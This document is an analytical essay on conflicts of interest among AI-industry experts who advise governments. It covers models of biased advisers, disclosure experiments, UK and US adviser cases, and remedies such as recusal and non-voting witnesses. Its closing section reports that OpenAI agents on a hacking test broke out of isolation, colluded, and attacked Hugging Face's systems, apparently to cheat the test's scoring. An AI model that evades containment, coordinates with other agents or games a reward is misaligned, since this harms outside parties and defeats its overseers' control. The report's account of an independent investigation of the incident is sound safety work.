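Krishna and Morgan (2001) asked in *A model of expertise* whether a decision-maker should consult two biased experts instead of one. In their model, both experts know the truth, they speak in turn, and nobody can verify what they say. Consulting a second expert never helps if both lean the same way, but always helps if they lean in opposite directions.

Suppose one developer's employee wants 0.1 more latitude than is safe, and a second developer's employee wants 0.2 more. If the first slightly exaggerates how much latitude is safe, the second is pleased and has no reason to object. The government does just as well listening only to the less biased of the two. A campaigner who wants 0.1 less latitude than is safe would object, but they would also object to the truth, because they want a stricter rule than the truth supports. Their objection alone therefore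 doesn't prove that the employee exaggerated. Krishna and Morgan show that one round of advice never reveals everything, even when the experts have opposing biases. A longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may reveal everything.

Opposed advisers are even more useful when they can produce evidence. A developer can withhold bad results, and an official who takes evidence at face value and never wonders what is missing will learn little from it. An opponent who holds the same results will hand them over. Milgrom and Roberts found that when interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for expertise and scepticism. This is probably the most encouraging result in the theory for a government short of experts, although in other settings the decision-maker needs both competition and scepticism.

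The advisers discussed so far already knew the facts. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's 1999 theory of advocates covers cases where someone still has to find them. As Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy*, the theory starts from the difficulty of paying one person to look for both sides of a case. Suppose a government can loosen its AI rules, tighten them or leave them alone. It cannot see how hard an investigator works and can base pay only on the final decision. If it pays for a change in the rules, an investigator who has found a reason to loosen them will stop looking, because a reason to tighten them would cancel it out, leaving the rules unchanged and the investigator unpaid. If it pays for leaving the rules alone, the investigator can collect the money without doing any work.

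The government can solve the problem by using two advocates, one who earns a bonus only if the rules are loosened and one who earns a bonus only if they are tightened. Suppose each advocate's search costs £10,000 of effort and has a 40% chance of finding evidence. An advocate wins the bonus by finding evidence when the other does not, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about £41,700 makes the search just worth the effort, and on average the government pays each advocate no more than the search costs.

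Courts work roughly like this, and so do many governments. Beniers and colleagues give the example of national budgets, where spending ministries first argue for more money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. They argue that taking turns can save money. When both advocates search at once and one finds evidence early, the other can at best keep the rules unchanged, and will give up unless the government pays for that outcome too. When they take turns, the government can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first found. But taking turns makes the decision slower or the search less thorough, and delay matters when developers release new models every few months.

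AI companies already have the incentive that Dewatripont and Tirole would give to the advocate for looser rules, since they keep the profits. Hardly anyone has a comparable incentive to find evidence for tighter rules, and those who look for it face higher costs. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey studied two adversaries who pay to gather public evidence before someone makes a decision. They predicted that when searching becomes more expensive for one adversary, that adversary gathers less evidence and the other gathers more. In a laboratory test, participants behaved much as predicted, making mistakes about 15% of the time. An AI developer can test its own model at any hour with the safeguards switched off, while a campaign group has to pay to use the public version. If the theory applies here, a government could get a more balanced picture by giving critics free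 access to models.

### When all AI companies want the same thing

A liability law that would cost every frontier developer money biases all their employees in the same direction. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the government then gains nothing from consulting more than one company adviser. The competition Milgrom and Roberts describe also fails, because no company wants to hand over the evidence that its competitors are withholding. Under Dewatripont and Tirole's scheme, every investigator would look for reasons to loosen the rules. If ten company experts agree that the law is unnecessary, an official should give their agreement little more weight than one expert's opinion.

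These models assume that every expert knows the same thing, but employees of different companies know about different AI systems and may make different honest mistakes. Averaging their answers would reduce the effect of those mistakes, though not of the bias they share. A government can therefore learn more from ten sincere advisers than from one on a technical question such as how long a test should last, even if all ten would prefer a shorter test.

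AI companies are sometimes opponents, as Anthropic and Meta may be over limits on open-weight models, and an official could usefully ask staff from both. Competitors also have opposing interests when a government decides whether one of them may release a model, which is part of the case for having them audit each other. But companies that are opponents on one question can be allies on another, so an official has to work out who gains and who loses separately for each question.

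A government can't rely on advisers' opposed interests alone if one side lacks the facts. In Krishna and Morgan's model, both experts know the truth, but a campaigner who opposes an AI company has rarely seen its internal test results. A critic who hasn't seen them can point out that a claim lacks support, or suggest a test the company should have run, but can't contradict the company about what it found.

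### What disclosure does to advice

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The models seem to support this approach, since a government that knows an adviser's bias can allow for it. But people may not respond to disclosure as the models predict, and several researchers have tested whether they do.

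*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment. Participants guessed the value of coins in a series of jars, which they saw briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers had a closer look and sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the participant's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers told only some of the participants with the second kind of adviser how that adviser was paid.

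Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who were paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers weren't told of this incentive, and about $24 when they were. Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical, and they went about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 without it. But the advice had risen by about $4, so disclosure still raised their guesses from about $17 to about $18, which left the advisers better off and the guessers worse off.

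Cain and colleagues give a strategic and a moral reason for the advisers' behaviour. The strategic reason is that an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice exaggerates it to compensate, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. The moral reason is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once the listener has been warned. In a doctoral dissertation with the same title, Cain describes disclosure as telling an audience to cover its ears while encouraging advisers to "yell even louder".

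Even if listeners knew how far a conflict of interest had shifted the advice, they would struggle to correct for it, because people are bad at ignoring a number once they have heard it. Cain describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The phone numbers strongly influenced the guesses, though everyone knew the numbers were irrelevant. A company's estimate that compliance would cost $50 million could influence an official in the same way, even one who has decided to ignore it.

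Disclosure can also make an adviser more persuasive. A patient who learns that a drug's manufacturer funds their doctor's research may conclude that the doctor is honest or especially knowledgeable. An AI engineer who discloses owning several million dollars in shares might make a similar impression, since the shares suggest seniority. Cain adds that people may feel pressure to satisfy an adviser's interest once the adviser has disclosed it. That pressure seems less likely to affect an official than a patient sitting across from a doctor.

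### How far the experiment applies

The coin experiment lasted one session, and the advisers had no reputation to protect. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) reports a similar experiment with jars of coins in which advisers did have one. It concludes that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition seems to have kept the advisers honest without disclosure. This offers governments little reassurance, because reputation depends on people finding out who was right. An experimenter can check by counting the coins, but if an adviser tells a government that a model is safe enough to release and nothing happens, the model may have been safe, or nobody may have tried to misuse it yet.

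Some laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review the disagreement and doubt that the favourable results apply widely. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Listeners know how to respond to a liar but have more trouble with an adviser who means well, as most company experts who advise governments probably do. Cain and Banker also have an interest in the question, since Cain helped run the original experiment.

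Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Deck and Tracy summarise research on American laws requiring drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, including generic versions, which suggests that it did more than counteract the marketing of expensive brands. A federal law passed in 2010 had little effect on average payments but concentrated larger payments on fewer doctors. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who took less than $100 and rose for those who took more. Disclosure may therefore have deterred doctors who had little to lose by refusing payments, without deterring the most heavily paid. Requiring AI advisers to publish their shareholdings might likewise persuade someone with a few thousand dollars in shares to sell them, but not someone with several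 million.

The most useful finding for officials comes from later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), in which listeners discounted biased advice better when they saw it directly alongside unbiased advice. A second opinion gives listeners some idea of how wrong the advice is, when disclosure alone would only warn them that it might be.

### What an official can do

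An official deciding whether a developer may release a model can settle the list of tests before anyone runs them and require the developer to hand over every result. A missing result then counts against the developer, as it should in Milgrom and Roberts' analysis. The official should also ask for transcripts and enough detail for someone else to repeat a sample of the tests. An official who lacks the expertise to draw up the list may need help, preferably from someone who would gain if the model failed.

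That person can then critique the results in writing, and the developer can reply. This gives the official something close to the debate with rebuttals that Krishna and Morgan recommend. The exchange takes longer than a single meeting with the developer's safety team. The critic also needs the same evidence, which the developer may refuse to share unless the law requires it or the critic agrees to keep the evidence confidential.

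Officials should still ask advisers to disclose their shares, pay and job prospects, because they need to know advisers' interests to tell whose are opposed. They should use the answers to decide whom else to ask, not as permission to rely on the advice. If an adviser could sell their shares, or someone without shares could do the job, removing the conflict is better than disclosing it. Don Moore, quoted in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, drew the same lesson from the coin experiment, saying that "the real problems are the conflicts themselves".

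Some questions will remain on which nobody can check the answer and every available expert is biased in the same direction. Officials can still ask whether a proposed rule is far too strict or roughly right, and treat the answer as a rough indication. They should be most careful with exact figures. If a developer's employee, who benefits from a high estimate, says a rule would delay the company's next model by nine months, the official cannot find out whether the true delay would be two months.

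## AI company people in government advisory roles

Britain and the United States have both taken advice on AI from people who invested in AI companies, worked for them or later joined them. Journalists, campaigners and members of parliament have found out a good deal about what these advisers owned, whom they met and which rules applied to them, but much less about what they advised. They can therefore rarely show that an adviser's ties to a company made a rule worse.

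### Investors on advisory bodies

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president until 2021. His fellow commissioners included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon, which compete for defence contracts. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) lists Schmidt's investments, including Abacus.AI and Rebellion Defense, which builds AI to sell to the military. The list dates from after the commission finished its work, so Schmidt may not have held every stake while he was chair.

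Schmidt disclosed his finances to the government in a 38-page document, but the government withheld all of it from the public. The commission also kept its meetings and records closed until a court ordered it to open them. Winters worked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the campaign group that brought the case.

The commission called for much more public spending on AI research, and later boasted on Twitter that its work had inspired hundreds of bills. Winters objects that the commission made no specific recommendations to protect individuals from harm. A chair biased by his investments might well have produced that emphasis, but so might a disinterested one, because the commission's subject was national security and many American politicians already wanted to outspend China.

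Winters cites a Politico report that Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid the salary of Marc Aidinoff while he worked in the White House science office, where he later became chief of staff. The office's lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

Investors still hold advisory posts. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sits on the president's council of science advisers, according to Common Dreams, and another venture capitalist, David Sacks, chairs it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down for safety, and OpenAI and xAI backed him. Sacks, the government's adviser, was less cautious than the companies on this question. White reported in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that he was dismissive.

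### Matt Clifford and Anthropic

Matt Clifford wrote Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and the prime minister agreed to all 50 of its recommendations, according to the Kennedy Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI*. In January 2025 Clifford became the prime minister's adviser on AI, an unpaid post. A minister told Parliament that Clifford had declared his interests and agreed safeguards with the technology department's most senior official (Clark, 2025, *Matt Clifford*). By February he had sold his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, according to an update to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024).

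Clifford gave up that post later in 2025 but continued to chair the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he planned to join Anthropic. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told MPs that officials had assessed the conflict of interest and agreed terms in August that let Clifford do both jobs. Under those terms, he would recuse himself from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not use what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage.

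News of Clifford's job at Anthropic became public on 2 September. The Stack reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, in a policy team of 70. Anthropic defended the arrangement by saying that ARIA's executives, not its chair, controlled procurement and spending on individual programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*).

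Clifford announced on 7 September that he would leave ARIA. He said he did not want his new job to become a distraction, but The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, thought the facts fitted both accounts. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reported that Onwurah called the decision right but still wanted to know how the situation had arisen.

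Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. The government set further terms for those two months. He had to stand aside from any decision about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic. ARIA could not agree partnerships with the company and had to tell the department every fortnight how it was applying the safeguards.

Wider recusal makes sense for the reason Davis gave about the professor on the grant committee. A chair could help Anthropic by opposing a grant to a rival start-up, even if no one mentioned Anthropic.

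Onwurah had also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. McDonald did not give an example in his reply, though he asked officials to look for ways to strengthen their procedures.

Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, complained that British start-ups would now compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was meant to be their champion. This objection concerns the contacts and knowledge Clifford took with him to Anthropic. Favouring the company while advising the prime minister would have been more serious, but nothing in the letters between MPs and ministers suggests that he did so.

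His new manager at Anthropic, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had also advised on AI policy. According to CFi.CN's *Anthropic任命前白宫官员应对特朗普AI监管挑战* (2026), Cuéllar, whom Anthropic hired in August 2026, had helped advance SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to report safety standards and incidents. Anthropic had publicly supported the law. The company may simply have hired someone who already agreed with its views, in which case the job offer did not influence his earlier advice.

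### The conditions on Rishi Sunak

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister until July 2024, became a paid part-time adviser to Anthropic in 2025 and took a similar role at Microsoft. In office he had launched the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and led the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Former ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before taking such jobs. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) sets out the committee's reasoning on Anthropic:

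| Concern | What the committee concluded | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The job might be a reward for decisions he made in office | Unlikely: he made no decisions specific to Anthropic, and met the company once, at a roundtable | None |
| He might use privileged information | His knowledge was 14 months old and the government had changed, but some of it might still be useful | Never use privileged information; for two years, advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and not on British government contracts |
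| He might give the company unfair access to government | If he initiated any contact for Anthropic, nobody could dispel the impression of lobbying | For two years, no lobbying and no initiating contact with the government for Anthropic |

The two-year limits ran from the day Sunak left office, so they expired in July 2026, about ten months after the committee wrote to him. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, but an outsider would struggle to detect a breach in a private conversation about strategy. The committee also relied on assurances from Sunak and Anthropic that his role would be internal.

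Sunak promised to give his pay to a charity that he and his wife founded. This greatly reduces his financial interest in the job, but Anthropic still benefits just as much from his insight and contacts.

### How many officials join AI companies

On 3 August 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted 98 former senior Biden administration officials who had moved to the AI industry. Nine days later, the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at over 100. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta 9.

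The project's researchers searched for former officials working for AI companies or sitting on their boards. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They counted chip makers, consultancies, lobbying groups and venture capital firms as part of the industry, and included officials whether or not they had worked on AI policy.

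This kind of search cannot show what share of senior officials joined AI companies, because it leaves out everyone who went elsewhere. Pirate Wires instead looked at 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy, and found that most of the top ones had gone to universities and think tanks. The tracker's numbers are also approximate, and the newsletter lists three former officials at Palantir in a heading but two in the text below it.

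The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, wants the next Democratic administration to keep people who have worked for AI companies out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. It also criticises Republicans, and keeps an "AI Villains Tracker" of the people who shape President Trump's AI policy.

Some of the hires would be valuable to any AI company because they can explain how government departments make decisions, even if they never did the company a favour in office. Two people joined OpenAI from the office that ran America's programme to boost chip manufacturing, and a former Pentagon official now leads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. The count cannot show whether any of the hires gave softer advice in the hope of a job.

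### Staff on loan from a research centre

America's Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows a university or think tank to lend an expert to the government and keep paying them. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one such loan, using documents obtained under freedom of information law. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Ben Buchanan from the same centre to help shape AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university monthly.

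Nearly all of the centre's funding came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main funders were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls, but according to the newspaper, the administration rescinded the rule anyway.

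Republican Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that such fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The connection between Buchanan's work and Anthropic's profits is indirect. Moskovitz funded a foundation that funded a centre that employed Buchanan, and taxpayers paid his salary while he was in the White House. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that the centre and its donors did not necessarily dictate his views, because donors often support people who already agree with them. Donors can still influence policy by helping experts who share their views build careers that bring them to a government's attention.

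Buchanan later became an outside adviser to Anthropic. In 2026 he and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was working at OpenAI by July, called on Congress to require third-party audits of developers' safety claims, as Tom's Hardware reported. Buchanan appeared to be arguing against Anthropic's interest, since audits would cost the company money and might embarrass it. But audits might also help Anthropic if it passed them more easily than its competitors did.

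### The bodies that test AI models

People also move between AI companies and the government bodies that test their models. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. The Daily Beast counted her among several people at the company with ties to the Democrats.

The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has struggled to keep a leader since. Collin Burns left after less than a week, and Chris Fall left without a public explanation in July 2026, after three months, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026). In November the centre still had no permanent head, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Politicians may now be a greater threat to its testers than AI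 companies are.

Britain's institute has been more stable, but its ties to the industry go beyond its leaders' former jobs and its chair's former stake in Anthropic. The British government signed a non-binding agreement with Anthropic in February 2025, according to ACOBA's letter about Sunak. Under the agreement, Anthropic works with the institute on research and testing, while the government explores using its Claude models in public services. A bad test result could therefore embarrass the government as well as Anthropic. The institute has still reported flaws in the models it tests.

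### How companies influence policy

Individual cases cannot show how common industry influence is or how it usually works. Nearly all the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named agenda-setting as a method of influence. Advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13 of the 17 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of the information that reaches officials in nine. Officials' deference to high-status companies and influence over the media each came up in seven.

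These figures show what a small group of experts had noticed or suspected, not how much each method achieved. Casper and colleagues found undisclosed business ties among the people who wrote an article on AI policy, which is at least some direct evidence of influence over research.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied whether companies control the information in public comments. American agencies generally must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before finalizing it. Some scholars fear that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

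Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited almost ten. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work. More than half of all commenters cited their own work at least once, and 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for over half of these self-citations.

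This is evidence against the fear that companies flood officials with research, at least in public comments. It does not show whether companies get the policies they want, because a single unpublished test result might influence an official more than ten citations. Tran and colleagues describe earlier findings that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. But they cite a study of 854 federal rules in which agencies usually left the binding text unchanged when they cited a comment.

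The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned that a rule is not proof of capture just because it matches what one group wanted. Export limits on chips may have suited Anthropic, and public spending on AI Schmidt, but officials had their own reasons for wanting both.

Public comments are also poor evidence of agenda-setting, the method that Wei's experts mentioned most. An agency decides which question to ask before it invites comments, so a company that wanted to influence that decision would have to speak to officials earlier, and probably in private.

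### The private talks of August 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for government reviews of advanced AI models before release. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that officials discussed it the next day with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework, but planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor.

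The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, reported that only the participating companies would learn the details. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public would not work if only tech companies knew what was in it (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter regulation, told Semafor that the government was creating an arbitrary licensing regime behind closed doors. Companies outside the talks also had a practical complaint, because it was hard to volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

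The framework was complete before the meeting on 4 August, so if companies influenced it, they probably did so earlier. They may have weakened it, strengthened it or changed nothing. With a published draft, outsiders could at least have compared the companies' requests with the final text. Independent experts could also have identified tests missing from the framework, giving officials the opposing advice the theory recommends.

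Private contact continued on 29 September, when Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complained that a handful of executives and officials were making decisions in backroom meetings with no political accountability. Austin cited a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place.

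The framework was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did stop them, Britain's institute could lose the early access its testing depends on.

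## Choosing experts who are both competent and independent

An official seems to need expertise in AI to choose an AI expert. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone but a doctor could tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople who rely on experts do so blindly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, agrees that a novice usually can't assess an expert's reasons, but thinks the novice can sometimes tell that one expert probably has better reasons than another.

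Goldman separates experts from people who merely have a reputation for expertise. In his strict sense, an expert holds many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. In a weaker sense, an expert may know only the evidence and other specialists' opinions of it. Governments can find strict experts on whether a current model reveals dangerous instructions, but there may be none on whether humans could control a far more capable model, because nobody has built one yet.

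### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman lists five things a novice can look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Outsiders cannot check most of the premises in an expert's argument, but they can notice when one side of a debate answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman takes this as some sign that the first side knows more, though he warns that coaching can also make a speaker seem polished. Confidentiality makes this sign less reliable in AI, because an engineer may be unable to give a good answer in public, and a company with no answer can claim to have a secret one. An official would need to hear confidential answers in private.

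Agreement among experts counts only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an official thinks a model has a 50% chance of being safe to release, and a typical expert approves 80% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. One expert's approval is twice as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, so it raises the official's estimate to 67%. A second expert who runs separate tests and also approves raises it to 80%. If the second expert repeats the first, the estimate stays at 67%, however many others do the same. Goldman proves that approval also adds nothing when it comes from someone who follows the first expert only some of the time, provided they are as likely to follow a mistake as a correct opinion. An official should therefore ask AI experts what they tested themselves before counting how many agree.

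Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement among experts, since the people who award them have checked that the holder shares their view of the fundamentals. AI evaluators have no standard licence, and even the highest honours are little help in choosing between experts who disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, but Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could threaten human survival, while LeCun has dismissed such fears. Experience of testing models at a frontier developer is probably more informative than a prize, but people who have it often have a conflict of interest.

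Novices can often investigate an expert's interests more easily than the expert's knowledge. Goldman cites an analysis of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies pay to study the drugs they expect to work. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, because a novice can't detect it by comparing the field's members with each other. In AI, describing models as powerful can help developers attract investors and safety groups attract donors, so both may exaggerate what models can do.

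Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and check. Officials could likewise ask each candidate, before a safety test, to predict how many hours outside testers will need to get past a model's safeguards. They could check the answer in a log without understanding how the testers did it, and after twenty forecasts they would have some idea whom to trust. But a good record on this year's models may not carry over to next year's. Warnings of disaster are also hard to score, because a warning that leads people to take precautions can look like a false alarm.

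Officials need some expertise even to use this evidence, because they have to judge whether a forecast was difficult or whether two experts' tests were separate. Governments therefore need at least a few specialists of their own. Wei and colleagues suggest investing in regulators' pay and professional development to make such careers more attractive.

### When a biased insider beats an unbiased outsider

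Statisticians have a standard formula for weighing an expert's knowledge against their independence. The expert's expected squared error equals the square of their bias plus the square of their spread. Bias is how far their average answer is from the truth. Spread, or standard deviation, is how much their answers vary around that average, for instance because they lack information.

Suppose a government again wants to know how much latitude to give AI developers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A company insider's answers are 0.2 too lenient on average, with a spread of 0.1. An outsider's answers are unbiased but have a spread of 0.25, because the outsider knows less. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI experts. The table assumes that advisers are sincere, that their random errors are independent and that the government averages their answers.

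| Advisers (illustrative numbers) | Bias of the average | Variance of the average | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insider | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| One outsider | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Five insiders with the same bias | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| One insider and one outsider | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| Five outsiders | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Two insiders with opposite biases | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

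The insider does slightly better than the outsider despite the bias, but would do worse if the bias were above about 0.23. Adding more insiders hardly helps, because the error cannot fall below 0.04 however many the government consults. Their close agreement may also make them look more reliable than they are. Two outsiders would have an error of about 0.031, which is lower than any number of insiders could achieve.

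Outsiders lose much of this advantage if they make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all rely on the same published test results. If half the variance in their answers came from a shared source, the error for five outsiders would triple to 0.0375.

Two insiders with opposite biases do best by far, and their biases don't have to cancel exactly. If one leaned 0.2 towards leniency and the other 0.1 towards strictness, the error would still be only 0.0075. But it is hard to find such a pair when every developer wants the same thing, as with a liability law.

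A government can also make its current outside experts more accurate by giving them access to the model and to internal test results. If that access halved an outsider's spread, the outsider's error would fall to about 0.016, less than a third of the insider's.

### How governments handle advisers' interests

American law allows some experts with conflicts of interest to advise the government. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires advisory committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints and, in most cases, to meet in public, but it does not require each member to be impartial.

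A criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, is stricter. It bars federal employees from taking a substantial part in a particular matter that affects their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child, an employer or an organisation they are discussing a job with. It also covers outside experts who serve as temporary government employees.

Officials can waive this ban, but they usually have to find that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's work. For temporary employees on an advisory committee, they can instead certify that the government's need for the expert outweighs the potential conflict of interest. AI safety is such a small field that an official could certify this for almost any leading expert. The statute also does not apply to committee members whom the government appoints to represent an industry, since their job is to argue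 for it. An AI company executive could join a committee as an industry representative and keep their shares without a waiver.

The European Union's AI Act puts independent experts and industry in separate bodies. A scientific panel of experts can alert the EU's AI Office to systemic risks from general-purpose models. Panel members need expertise in AI, must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and have to declare their interests publicly. Read strictly, the independence requirement would exclude both OpenAI's staff and a professor who sells a small AI product. Companies can join an advisory forum, alongside campaigners and academics.

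*Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2023) proposed an expert group for the EU's law on online platforms, with about 30 members from civil society, public bodies and independent research. Members could ask for compensation, and the European Commission could fund the group from the supervisory fees the largest platforms pay. The same arrangement in AI would help experts with no company salary take part without making them dependent on any one company.

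UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, treats an assessor as having a conflict of interest if the applicant's organisation pays them more than £5,000 a year, or if they own any shares in a company named in the application. These rules, set out in UKRI's *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors, reviewers and panellists*, cover grants, not advice on regulation. But a similar numerical limit would suit an official who cannot judge how biased someone is.

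Each of the usual remedies either costs the government some knowledge or leaves some bias in place.

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it costs or leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Keeps out everyone with a current tie | The government loses what they know |
| Sale of shares | Ends the adviser's stake in the share price | Loyalty remains, and so does fear of dismissal if they keep the job; private shares can be hard to sell |
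| Recusal | Keeps advisers out of decisions about their own company | They can still favour it when judging competitors |
| Disclosure | Tells officials whose interests are opposed | Officials still don't know how far the advice leans |
| Balanced panel | Sets opposed biases against each other | Fails when every available insider leans the same way |
| Fixed-term secondment | Puts the adviser under government supervision, and on government pay if the company stops paying | An adviser who expects to return still has a reason to please the company |
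| Witness without a vote | Gives officials the insider's knowledge without the insider's vote | A persuasive witness can still sway the voters |

Hearing company staff as witnesses is the most promising of these options, because it is closest to the earlier example, which paired an insider with an outsider. America's drug regulator already seats non-voting industry representatives on its advisory committees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a similar rule at two American heart organisations that write medical guidelines. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. The rule works best if some of the voters know enough to challenge what the non-voting members say.

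### The dispute over the Hugging Face investigation

Companies and governments both have difficulty choosing a competent, independent expert to investigate an AI developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test and had meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how to cheat the test's scoring system.

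OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to investigate together with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

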